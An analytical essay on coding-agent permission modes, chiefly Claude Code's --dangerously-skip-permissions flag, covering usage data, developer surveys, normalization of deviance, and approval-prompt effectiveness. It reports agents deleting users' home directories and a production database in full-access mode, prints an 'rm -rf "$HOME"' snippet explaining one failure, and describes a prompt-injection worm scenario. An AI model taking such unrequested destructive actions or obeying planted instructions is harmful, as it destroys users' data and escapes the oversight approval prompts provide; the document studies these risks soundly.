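On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It extended the change to every plan on September 28, according to a chronology by the coding-tools company Morph (2026) in *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*. Developers who had already chosen a default kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. Those who had set `bypassPermissions` in their personal settings therefore stayed in bypass mode unless they agreed to switch.

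The flag kept its name after this change, but most users had less reason to use it, so comparing the share of sessions in bypass mode before and after August would give some idea of how much its use depended on approval prompts. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a later figure. Its October 22 update to the August post announced auto mode for more of its apps but added no new count of bypass sessions.

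A later count would also need some care because, according to Morph's chronology, Claude Code has ignored `bypassPermissions` in a project's own settings file since the beginning of September. Before that, a team could put the setting in a shared repository and start every colleague's sessions in bypass mode. Some of the June sessions may have begun that way, without the user typing or reading the flag.

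Other companies have published much less. Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that most of the text Codex's desktop app processed within OpenAI came from sessions in Auto-review, the company's version of review by a second model. That measure weights long sessions more heavily, covers only employees and doesn't show how much of the rest came from Full Access.

Anthropic's February study includes agents that other companies built on its models. About 80% of their actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic treats the results as upper limits because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The figures also don't measure how many of the remaining agents once had a safeguard that someone switched off.

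Cursor, GitHub, Microsoft and Google don't seem to have released usage figures for their modes that skip approval prompts. Most of these modes have neutral or joking names, so the published counts can't show whether developers use modes with such names more than one labeled "dangerously".

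## What makes developers switch approval off?

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode in June 2026, but that figure doesn't show why. Developers may find the prompts too frequent, or want the agent to work while nobody is there to answer. Some may trust the agent after months of good results, or run it in a container where it can't do much damage. Others may be in a hurry or not know the risk. A danger label should help most with developers who don't know the risk, because it gives them information they lack. Someone who has already isolated the agent has followed the usual advice and has less reason to heed the word "dangerously".

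Two surveys cover most of these causes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Both relied on volunteers, so their percentages may not hold for developers in general. Both also asked mainly how people handle approval prompts, which is only indirect evidence about why people choose bypass mode. A developer who clicks "yes" without reading could still notice something in a prompt, but bypass mode shows almost no prompts.

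### Too many questions

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI blame the approval prompts. They report that Codex's default mode made users authorize simple Python scripts and ordinary network requests, and that the resulting frustration created new risks in three ways. Some users switched to Full Access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts. Others wrote rules so broad that Codex could run almost anything outside the sandbox. Others kept the prompts but approved commands they didn't fully understand, because they lacked the expertise, were tired of reviewing, or both.

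Only switching to Full Access involves an option that can carry a danger label. If OpenAI made that option sound more frightening and changed nothing else, users would be just as frustrated and could still write broad rules or approve commands without thinking. Trębacz and colleagues gave usage evidence only for broad rules, so it isn't clear how often users switch to Full Access or approve commands without thinking.

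One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that having to click every few seconds cancels out the speed an agent is supposed to bring. This developer sometimes goes straight to bypassing permissions. Another reads each request before approving it and finds this exhausting.

People respond very differently to the same kind of prompts. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% approved them by default. But 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. Interruption can't be the whole reason developers switch approval off, since more than a fifth of respondents would rather put up with it.

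Developers seem to object to being asked about routine commands, not to every question. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so most prompts take up the user's time without changing what the agent does.

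*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. The researchers believe that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

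These reports can't show how often annoyance leads people to turn off approval. People tend to post about damage rather than uneventful sessions, and many don't explain why they had changed their settings. In a more direct example, Anthropic reports that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at the software company Gusto toward bypassing the checks entirely, but this comes from a customer story that promotes auto mode.

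### Nobody there to answer

Reducing approval prompts from 20 to five doesn't help much when a developer leaves an agent working overnight, because a single prompt can hold up the job until morning.

One of the largest published examples comes from Anthropic. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler. On a long task, Claude Code would eventually stop and wait for a person to answer a question or give it more instructions. Carlini put each agent in a loop that started a new session whenever the previous one ended, and added `--dangerously-skip-permissions` so that approval prompts wouldn't stop the work. The agents needed nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. Each agent worked in a container without internet access, and Carlini told readers not to run the loop on their actual machines.

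Nobody was at the keyboard during this scripted run, so annoyance at approval prompts had little to do with the choice to switch approval off. In such runs, Claude Code by default denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has approved it in advance, for example with an allow rule. After a denial, the agent has to find another way to do the task or leave it unfinished.

Developers have other options for unattended work. For automated pipelines, Anthropic recommends a setting called `dontAsk`, which limits Claude Code to actions that the developer has approved in advance or that never need approval, such as reading the project's files. This works well for a nightly test run that always uses the same few commands, but less well for an agent writing a compiler, because nobody can list in advance the commands it will choose as it works. Since March 2026, developers can also use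 auto mode.

The flag's name matters more in scripts than in ordinary sessions, at least at first. Claude Code doesn't show its one-time warning dialog in scripted runs, so the word "dangerously" is the only built-in warning. But a developer only has to read it once, when writing the script. Carlini's loop used the same line to start session after session. Anthropic's 25% figure excludes scripted runs, so it leaves out the group with the most practical reason to use the flag.

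The ability to walk away also matters to people who sit at their computers all day. For Willison, Claude Code in bypass mode "genuinely feels like a completely different product". The default mode at the time required his constant attention and his approval every few steps. In bypass mode, he asked it to get a text-recognition model working on an unfamiliar computer. It took 40 minutes and three more messages from him, and in the meantime he had breakfast and worked on other things. He finished three such projects in 48 hours. None was a priority, and he took them on because they could run in the background.

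If Willison is right, approval prompts tie up far more of a developer's time than the clicking itself. Suppose a 40-minute task has 12 prompts and each takes five seconds to answer. The clicking takes only a minute, but the developer has to stay nearby for all 40. A danger label that might deter someone from switching approval off to save one minute is much less likely to do so when switching it off also frees the other 39.

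Willison is an enthusiast who chose examples that had gone well. But Anthropic described the same need when it announced auto mode, and Trębacz and colleagues wrote that Codex's limits often made long background sessions impossible.

### Trust or habit

Anthropic attributes the higher rate of automatic approval among experienced users to trust that builds over time. One developer's account, simplythought's *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, closely fits that pattern. It describes handing over more work with each new version of Claude. The author no longer needed to write code after a release in September 2025, no longer needed to review it after another in November, and began using the flag after a third in early 2026. At each stage, the author asked "Why am I the limiting factor here?" and usually concluded that the reason was a lack of trust in the models.

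The account also shows how quickly a developer who has decided to skip approval can stop seeing the danger label. The author wrote a small script that adds `--dangerously-skip-permissions` whenever they type `claude`.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.0% of respondents were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation, and 31.8% supervised an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times. These answers are about granting permission and supervising agents, but trust probably also influences the decision to turn permission prompts off.

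Some people become less careful without becoming more trusting. In the same survey, 33.6% said they had grown less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". This is closer to habituation than to trust, because the interviewee was responding to repetition rather than to evidence that the agent was safe. Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign that the user wants such actions approved automatically.

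Even trust based on good results can be misplaced. Six months of editing code without trouble shows that an agent can handle ordinary work, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to its first web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions.

Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Testing got a 4 or 5 from 53% of respondents, and planning from only 34%. But differences between activities explained just 2.1% of the variation in ratings, while developers' general tendency to give agents more or less autonomy explained 27.6%.

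Neither factor explains the other 70.3%, so this result is easy to overstate. Some of that remainder could be random error, and some could reflect individual patterns, such as one developer trusting agents with tests but not documentation and another doing the reverse. The 27.6% also doesn't show why developers differ. They may have different levels of trust, different employers or different computers to protect, and some people choose higher numbers on any scale. Wu and colleagues suggest that the tools contribute too, since many apply one permission setting to a whole session or project. A developer who turns on bypass mode to run some tests also gets it for every other activity in that session.

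### A safer place to run

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, a higher share than for trust. For clear limits on the agent's access, the share was 81.3%. Three of the interviewees paid less attention to requests in a controlled or isolated environment because they relied on the sandbox.

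People who publicly explain why they use the flag tend to advise isolating the agent. Willison ended his talk by urging the audience to live dangerously, but in a sandbox. simplythought created a separate user account for Claude that can't act as an administrator and can change files only in its own folders and shared ones. Most of its passwords and keys give it read-only access. The author called this "far less than perfect isolation" but thought it would stop "a bumbling intern" from destroying anything important.

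The simplythought author wanted to remove the prompts to work faster, and the isolation of a separate account made the risk acceptable. A danger label could help someone in that position by leading them to set up the account first. The same number of people would use the flag, so a usage count would show no deterrence, but fewer of them would be in danger.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that many developers don't add protections before giving agents more freedom. If people gave agents more freedom because they had added protections, the respondents who granted the most autonomy should also have reported more safeguards. The researchers compared autonomy in each of the 11 activities with the use of each of 10 safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access, and found no statistically significant link in any of the 110 pairs. Some real links may have been too small to detect. Still,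 people who write articles about their agent setups are probably more careful than most, or at least more likely to mention their precautions.

Both surveys can be right, since most people may feel safer approving actions in a sandbox while few set one up before giving an agent more freedom on their own machine.

A strict sandbox can lead people to remove protection. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox was a poor fit for the work, either because it blocked something the developer needed, such as a test suite, or because it left the agent free to damage valuable files inside the sandbox. When a command fails in a sandbox, some tools ask the user whether to run it again outside. According to Zhong and colleagues, users who are asked repeatedly may turn the sandbox off entirely. Doing so removes a boundary that works even when they aren't paying attention.

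### Deadlines

Time pressure makes people check less. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything", and that they test the result and ship it if it works. Another often approves requests without much thought when rushing to finish. In the survey, 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, but the question didn't separate those three causes.

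Wu and colleagues found that half of their respondents admitted to sometimes approving code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Respondents who agreed more strongly that they did this also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

This evidence concerns what people read, and neither study connects deadlines to bypass mode. A deadline is a poor explanation for a default that stays in place for months, though it could easily explain why a developer is careless for an afternoon. A developer might turn on bypass mode to meet a deadline, find that nothing goes wrong, and never turn it off. To check whether this is common, researchers would have to track developers' settings before and after a deadline.

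### Knowing the risk

Wu and colleagues' results don't support the idea that developers who approve an agent's actions without close review are careless about everything. The researchers asked how often respondents approved seven types of action this way, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, the figure was 67%. With groups this small, the six-point gap could easily be due to chance.

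The 61% includes people who often approved only one type of action without close review. The most common type was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, which 36% of respondents often approved this way, compared with 21% for secrets and other sensitive files. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, but the result shows that a developer can be careful about an agent's code without being equally careful about its actions.

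In an earlier study, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99, and concluded that they control agents through planning and supervision. Two of the 13 turned down extra software packages that an agent tried to install, so their control wasn't limited to reading code. But Huang and colleagues were studying software quality, and most of what they recorded concerned design, prompts and checking results. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers' control may not extend beyond the code.

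Another possible explanation is that developers approve risky actions because nobody has told them about the danger. Wu and colleagues asked whether respondents knew of any security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, such as an agent writing passwords into code. Those who did were more likely to approve actions without close review:

| Knew of an incident or worrying practice? | Often approved some action without close review | Did not | Share who did | Odds |
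|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 103 | 44 | 70% | 2.34 |
| No | 20 | 26 | 43% | 0.77 |

The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. Dividing 2.34 by 0.77 gives an odds ratio of about 3, but the first group was only about 1.6 times as likely to approve without close review (70% versus 43%).

People who use agents more may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, and for how they had been recruited. The odds ratio fell only slightly, to 2.76 (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). If 43% of people who knew of no incidents approved actions without close review, that ratio would mean about 68% of people who knew of incidents did the same. The ends of the interval would correspond to about 50% and 82%, so the true gap could be modest or very large.

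The survey recorded carelessness and knowledge of incidents at the same time, so it can't establish that learning about incidents makes people careless. The carelessness could have come first, since a developer who approves everything has more chances to find a password in the agent's code and would then count as someone who knows of an incident. The adjustment may also have missed important differences, because two people who have both used agents daily for a year can differ greatly in their workload and in what they ask the agents to do. One interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

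Simple ignorance of the risks is unlikely to be the main reason developers switch approval off. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 73% of respondents knew of at least one incident or worrying practice, and 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. The word "dangerously" therefore gives most of these people a warning they have already had. It could still remind them of the risk when they make the choice, but the survey didn't test this.

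Developers may also know that agents are risky in general without knowing what a particular command will do. In 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. A frightening name on the opt-out can't provide that information. It may even be part of the reason people stop reading the prompts, if they conclude that the prompts don't help them either.

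### The question about the name

Neither paper reports asking participants about the name of the flag or setting that turns off approval. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask about allow rules, so their study can't show whether people who avoid bypass mode use broad allow rules instead.

The people most relevant to deterrence are the 22.4% in Salerno and colleagues' survey who refused blanket permission. Some of them may have decided against the flag because they saw the word "dangerously". Others may work under a company rule, have lost files to an agent before, or prefer to approve things themselves. The published results don't separate these reasons, so the flag's name could account for anywhere from none to most of the refusals.

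The surveys also don't show whether people who turned off approval hesitated over the setting's name or used a tool whose setting has no danger label. Wu and colleagues' respondents could help answer this, because 91.1% of them used at least two agents. Many must have used both Claude Code, whose flag is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Copilot, which calls a similar setting "Allow all". Researchers could ask them which tools they run without prompts. If they used "Allow all" freely but avoided Claude Code's flag, that would be the first sign from coding agents that the word "dangerously" deters anyone, although the two tools also differ in other ways.

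## Has running agents without approval become accepted practice?

Running a coding agent without approval prompts is common, but how far people accept it depends on where the agent runs. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started that way in June 2026, and experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do. Vendors and developers openly recommend it inside a container, but even enthusiasts call it a risk on an ordinary laptop. Some critics think the people who take that risk are repeating a mistake NASA made with the space shuttle.

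### What Vaughan found at NASA

On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had let hot gas escape from one of the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

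The sociologist Diane Vaughan took up the case because she believed NASA's managers had broken safety rules to keep to their schedule. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that about halfway through a year of reading testimony she realized she "had made a tremendous mistake". The actions she had taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". Engineers could examine the O-rings only after a shuttle came back. They would work out what had gone wrong and fix it, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to regard the O-rings as an acceptable risk.

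Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Behavior that outsiders see as deviant becomes normal to the people inside an organization, who may be following every procedure. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck its wing. The investigation board, which included Vaughan, made similar findings.

### The argument about agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in 2025. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* quotes his argument that companies treat language model output as reliable even though the models don't consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker has tampered with what they read. Usually nothing goes wrong, he says, so companies relax their guard or drop human oversight, confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

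That passage is about companies, but Willison (2025) applied the idea to himself in *2025*, his review of the year. He wrote that he ran agents in YOLO mode all the time, knew the risks well and hadn't yet been harmed, "and that's the problem".

For an opt-out like `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, the argument has four steps:

1. A developer ignores a safety rule, such as Anthropic's advice to use the flag only in an isolated environment, and no harm follows.
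2. The developer takes the lack of harm as proof that the practice is safe.
3. The standard shifts, and colleagues stop thinking of the rule as one that applies to them.
4. A well-known name or a joke, such as "YOLO mode", makes the practice easier to share.

Vaughan found that NASA's staff didn't need to break a rule, because their own procedures had come to accommodate the fault. Vendors are therefore a closer parallel to NASA than individual rule-breakers are. Microsoft, for example, makes every Copilot session in a separate working copy of a project use Allow all, so a developer who runs one is following the product's rules.

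NASA's engineers also had repeated evidence that something was wrong and learned to live with it, whereas a developer whose sessions have all gone well has had no such warning. A closer match would be a developer whose agent has deleted the wrong folder three times, and who restored it from a backup each time and carried on.

### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose that every session without approval prompts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm. The figure is invented, since nobody has published a real one. The chance that a developer gets through 200 sessions without harm is then:

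(1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 82% of developers would therefore have a clean record after 200 sessions. If the risk were ten times smaller, 98% would. A clean record is only about 1.2 times as likely at the lower risk, so it hardly helps a developer tell the two risks apart.

| Sessions | No serious harm, if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | No serious harm, if the risk is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 99.5% |
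| 200 | 82% | 98% |
| 750 | 47% | 93% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 74% |

A developer would need roughly 3,000 sessions without harm to rule out a 1 in 1,000 risk per session at the confidence level researchers usually expect. At that risk, almost half of developers would have seen no harm after 750 sessions.

The effect on a community is larger than the effect on any one person. If 1,000 developers ran 200 sessions each at this risk, they would have about 200 harmful sessions in total, and about 180 developers would have at least one. The other 820 or so would have had none, and could honestly recommend running agents without approval from their own experience.

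Sessions without incident are some evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent destroyed files in one session out of 20, a developer would almost certainly notice within 200 sessions. A vendor that pooled data from millions of sessions could measure a small risk quite precisely. For a developer with good backups, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing files may be worth taking.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same and that sessions go wrong independently of each other. Both assumptions make a clean record look more informative than it is. A new model may behave in ways the old one didn't, and an attacker who tampers with a popular software package could harm thousands of developers on the same day, even if none of them had any trouble for years before.

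### Signs of acceptance

Developers have made the flag part of their routine. Some, like the simplythought author, have a script add it automatically. GitHub warns Copilot users against such aliases, which suggests that some of them create them. Google's Antigravity CLI has also adopted the flag's name.

Anthropic's own February 2026 post about building a C compiler prints Carlini's loop in full, including the flag, so readers can copy it. The advice to run it in a container is a single sentence in parentheses just above the code. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products for a living, called the thought of programmers deploying software they had never personally verified "a real concern". His concern is more about unchecked code than about missing approval prompts.

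The joke name is harder to interpret. "YOLO", short for "you only live once", admits the danger while making light of it. It is also much easier to say or type than `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which Willison called "a bit of a mouthful". Nobody seems to have measured whether the nickname attracted new users or only gave existing ones something shorter to type. A company that wanted to present the feature as ordinary would probably drop both the joke and the warning. Cursor did replace "YOLO mode" with plainer names, but it may only have wanted a name that corporate customers would take seriously.

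Not everyone accepts running agents without approval. *--dangerously-skip-permissions* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that some people who work on AI safety let coding agents run completely unrestricted, and calls this "a bad standard to have". The post answers three defenses of the practice but doesn't predict disaster, and it concedes that anyone who lets Claude run code on their computer will "probably be fine (as of January 2026)".

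One defense of running agents without approval is that they haven't caused a catastrophe yet. The author replies that if models improve slightly every two months, people can get "frog-boiled" into more risk by keeping the same habits. Unlike in the NASA story, the developer's behavior stays the same while the danger grows. The author recommends deciding in advance which losses are acceptable. Someone who can live with a small chance of losing all their files should say so explicitly, and later check whether that is still the worst that could happen.

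Another defense is that the benefits outweigh the risks. The author accepts that the benefits are real but doubts that anyone can weigh them fairly, because developers see the time saved every day but rarely see the risk. The author thinks it's better to put a hard limit on the damage an agent can do and then work as fast as possible within it. The last defense comes only from people who expect a sudden leap to superhuman AI and think local permission settings won't matter after that. The author answers that weaker agents can still run malicious code or steal information in the meantime.

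The replies show little agreement, even among readers who take AI risk seriously. One commenter who still used the prompts complained of 100 requests an hour and admitted to approving them without looking closely. Another had written a plugin that automatically accepts Claude Code's prompts, with a list of which ones to answer. The plugin is a small example of displacement, since it does much of what the flag does under a name, `claude_auto_proceed`, that contains no danger label.

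Bypass mode no longer seems to be the usual practice at Anthropic. In July 2026, Anthropic staff told Willison that "almost every single person" there used auto mode, though they were promoting it at the time and gave no figures. If they were right, most of the company's employees no longer approve each action themselves but still have the agent's actions reviewed.

### When agents deleted files

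If people skip approval because nothing bad has happened, a well-publicized loss should change their minds. Several happened in 2026.

In March, a developer in Australia was using the Codex app on Windows with GPT-5.4 in Full Access mode when the project suddenly appeared empty. The developer reported in an OpenAI forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), that files were also missing from the desktop and several other project folders. The developer hadn't asked for any deletion and called the report "another confirmed case".

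Four months later, people were still losing files in the same mode, now with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The investor and company founder Matt Shumer said that it had deleted almost everything on his Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database, the live data behind a working product. *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, a news report on the case, quotes his reaction: "This has never happened to me before with any other model, ever." His earlier record without such losses came from using different models. OpenAI's own tests before release had found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, a category that includes deleting data, more often than its predecessor.

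Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the cause in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. The deletions happened most commonly in Full Access mode, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review switched on. The model wanted a temporary folder and tried to create one by changing `HOME`, the setting that tells programs where a user's personal files are. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake. These two lines show how such an error could happen:

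```
export HOME=/tmp/scratch
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

When run together, the commands delete only the scratch folder. But if the agent runs them separately and the first one's change doesn't carry over, the second deletes everything the user owns.

Daniel Vaughan (2026), a commentator on Codex and not the sociologist, writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported deletion happened in Full Access with no sandbox, whereas Sottiaux says only "most commonly". The sandbox would normally have blocked this error, because the home directory lies outside the project's folder. In Lemos's case, Daniel Vaughan reports that the model had decided to run "destructive integration tests" on the database, which is a different error from a misdirected cleanup.

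The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI began updating its documentation, steering users toward safer permission modes and adding safeguards. 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists later fixes, including instructions to Codex not to reuse settings like `HOME` and stronger automated checks on risky deletions. OpenAI also said that such deletions shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode. This suggests that it considers Full Access a normal way to use Codex, since it treated the deletions as its own bug rather than as a consequence of users ignoring a warning.

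It is much less clear whether users changed their habits. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people stopped using Full Access after July, and data losses continued elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, about Claude Code, is weaker evidence because it relies on a Reddit post that the poster has since deleted.

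The security company Cyera, in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, counted 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage. The count can't show whether accidents are more common in some approval modes than in others, because that would require knowing how many sessions ran safely in each mode. Researchers would also have to account for users who approved the damaging command themselves.

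### Willison's Challenger forecast

In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (January 2026), Willison forecast a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within a year. He said that he, like others, runs agents with almost unlimited powers and thinks "oh, it's fine" each time his computer doesn't get wiped, and he expected this reasoning to end badly. The worst case he imagined was a worm. Hidden instructions would take over a developer's agent, which would copy them into any software packages the developer publishes, and so reach the agents of everyone who uses those packages.

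With less than four weeks of 2026 left, no attack of that kind and scale appears to have happened. The July deletions wiped people's computers, but they were accidents affecting few users, whereas Willison had forecast an attack. In August he wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year". He welcomed Anthropic's test results for auto mode but wanted independent confirmation. He doubted that any reviewing model could catch an instruction to download an ordinary-looking package that steals data.

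Willison admits that every six months he has predicted a headline-grabbing attack, and that none has happened. One year without an attack is weak evidence that the risk is low, for the same reason that 200 sessions without an incident are, but repeated failed forecasts are stronger evidence. If the chance of such an attack had been one in two in every half-year, four half-years in a row without one would happen only about 6% of the time. So the annual risk is probably lower than his forecasts implied, though it could still be far too high for an attack that might spread to thousands of machines. Willison also predicted that the industry would solve sandboxing in 2026, and progress on that would make such an attack less likely.

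### The container reply

Many developers who use the flag would say that none of this applies to them because they run the agent in a container. One of the LessWrong commenters does this, and another's only advice was to "box it in docker" (Docker is a popular container program). These developers aren't breaking the rule in step one of the argument, since Anthropic recommends isolation. They also expect the agent to make mistakes and have limited the damage those mistakes can do, rather than relying on a clean record.

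In Carlini's project, one of the agents mistakenly ran a command that killed every running copy of `bash`, the program its own loop depended on, and so shut itself down. On a laptop, the same command could have interrupted the owner's other work. Willison similarly argues that agents running on a vendor's servers, such as Claude Code for web, can work in YOLO mode (without asking for approval) by default because there is no personal computer for them to damage.

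This is a good reply, and it makes "deviance" the wrong word for much of what people do with the flag. But a container protects only what is outside it. If a developer copies the password for a production database into the container, the agent can use it to delete the database. If the container has open internet access, an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions can send out source code or keys it finds inside. In his 2025 talk, Willison called restricting files the easy part of sandboxing and restricting the network the "really hard" part. Carlini's agents had no internet access, which works for building a compiler but not for a project that has to download libraries.

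Another LessWrong commenter wouldn't trust even a virtual machine to contain an agent on an important computer, arguing that coding agents are nearly as good as human experts at finding security holes and might break out. This standard is stricter than most vendors' and would rule out the setup that nearly everyone else in the discussion recommends.

The reply also applies only to people who isolate their agents, and nobody has published how many do. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom had more safeguards in place. Bypassing approval is a sensible response to tedious prompts if most bypass sessions run in containers. But if most run on ordinary laptops, people are repeating the advice to "use a container" without following it, which is much closer to what Rehberger describes.

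## How much protection does a developer lose by skipping the prompts?

The word "dangerously" in an opt-out's name implies that the default is much safer. For a coding agent that asks before it acts by default, this is true only if people use the approval prompts to stop dangerous commands. Anthropic, whose own flag has "dangerously" in its name, provides the best evidence that they seldom do.

### What the approval rate leaves out

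Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97%, which it took as a sign that many users click through by reflex. It contrasted this with the plans Claude presents for approval, 39% of which users reject.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 prompts are for a dangerous command. Someone who reads every prompt and refuses only those ten approves 99.9%, and someone who never reads approves 100%. At August's 97% approval rate, users refuse about 300 of the 10,000, so if dangerous commands are that rare, most refusals must have other causes, such as the agent working on the wrong file. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because agents may have made better requests by August and auto mode had given people who disliked the prompts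 a way to avoid them.

Developers may also reject plans more often than commands for reasons other than inattention to the commands. A plan proposes how to do a job, so a developer can reject it over a matter of taste, while a request to run `npm test` leaves little to object to. A study would have to show developers a dangerous command to find out whether they would notice it.

### One dangerous command each

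Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment that existed only for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

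The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

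People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (about 5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If people noticed dangers that auto mode fails to block, they should have refused more of the commands it allowed.

Testers also refused less often as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A developer who saw seven prompts per task, as in the library update described earlier, would pass 50 during the eighth task.

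Some of that drop may reflect which testers were still answering prompts. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than people who read, and Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command or how many testers saw it late. But code reviewers show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyzed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents. Between their early and late reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the rate at which they asked for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code from the agents could explain part of that.

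The main reason to doubt the 13.6% is the study's setting. A tester with no files or customers at stake has little reason to read closely, and may assume that nothing in the study's environment can break. In browser research, people heeded warnings more often in the field than in the laboratory, so developers at work might also refuse more often than the testers did. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

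Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. Every tester answered prompts, and no group saw a different label, so the experiment measures how much protection the prompts give but not whether a frightening name for the opt-out keeps anyone using them.

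### What a label can save

If agents attempt 1,000 commands like those in the experiment, practically all of them run in bypass mode. In Manual mode, people who review as the testers did stop about 136, or about 50 late in a long session. A label on the flag doesn't improve the prompts, so if these rates hold, moving a user from bypass mode back to prompts stops at most about 136 of the 1,000 commands at this step.

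It would save that many only if everyone heeded it. In the invented two-name comparison at the start, the frightening name moved only 20 of 300 flag users back to prompts, because most of the users it deterred wrote a broad allow rule instead. If the 1,000 dangerous commands are spread evenly across those 300 developers, about 67 reach a prompt, and the developers refuse about nine of them.

Which mode deterred users switch to matters more than how many are deterred. A label that moved a user from bypass mode to auto mode would save about 890 of the 1,000, six to seven times as many as a label that moved the same user to prompts.

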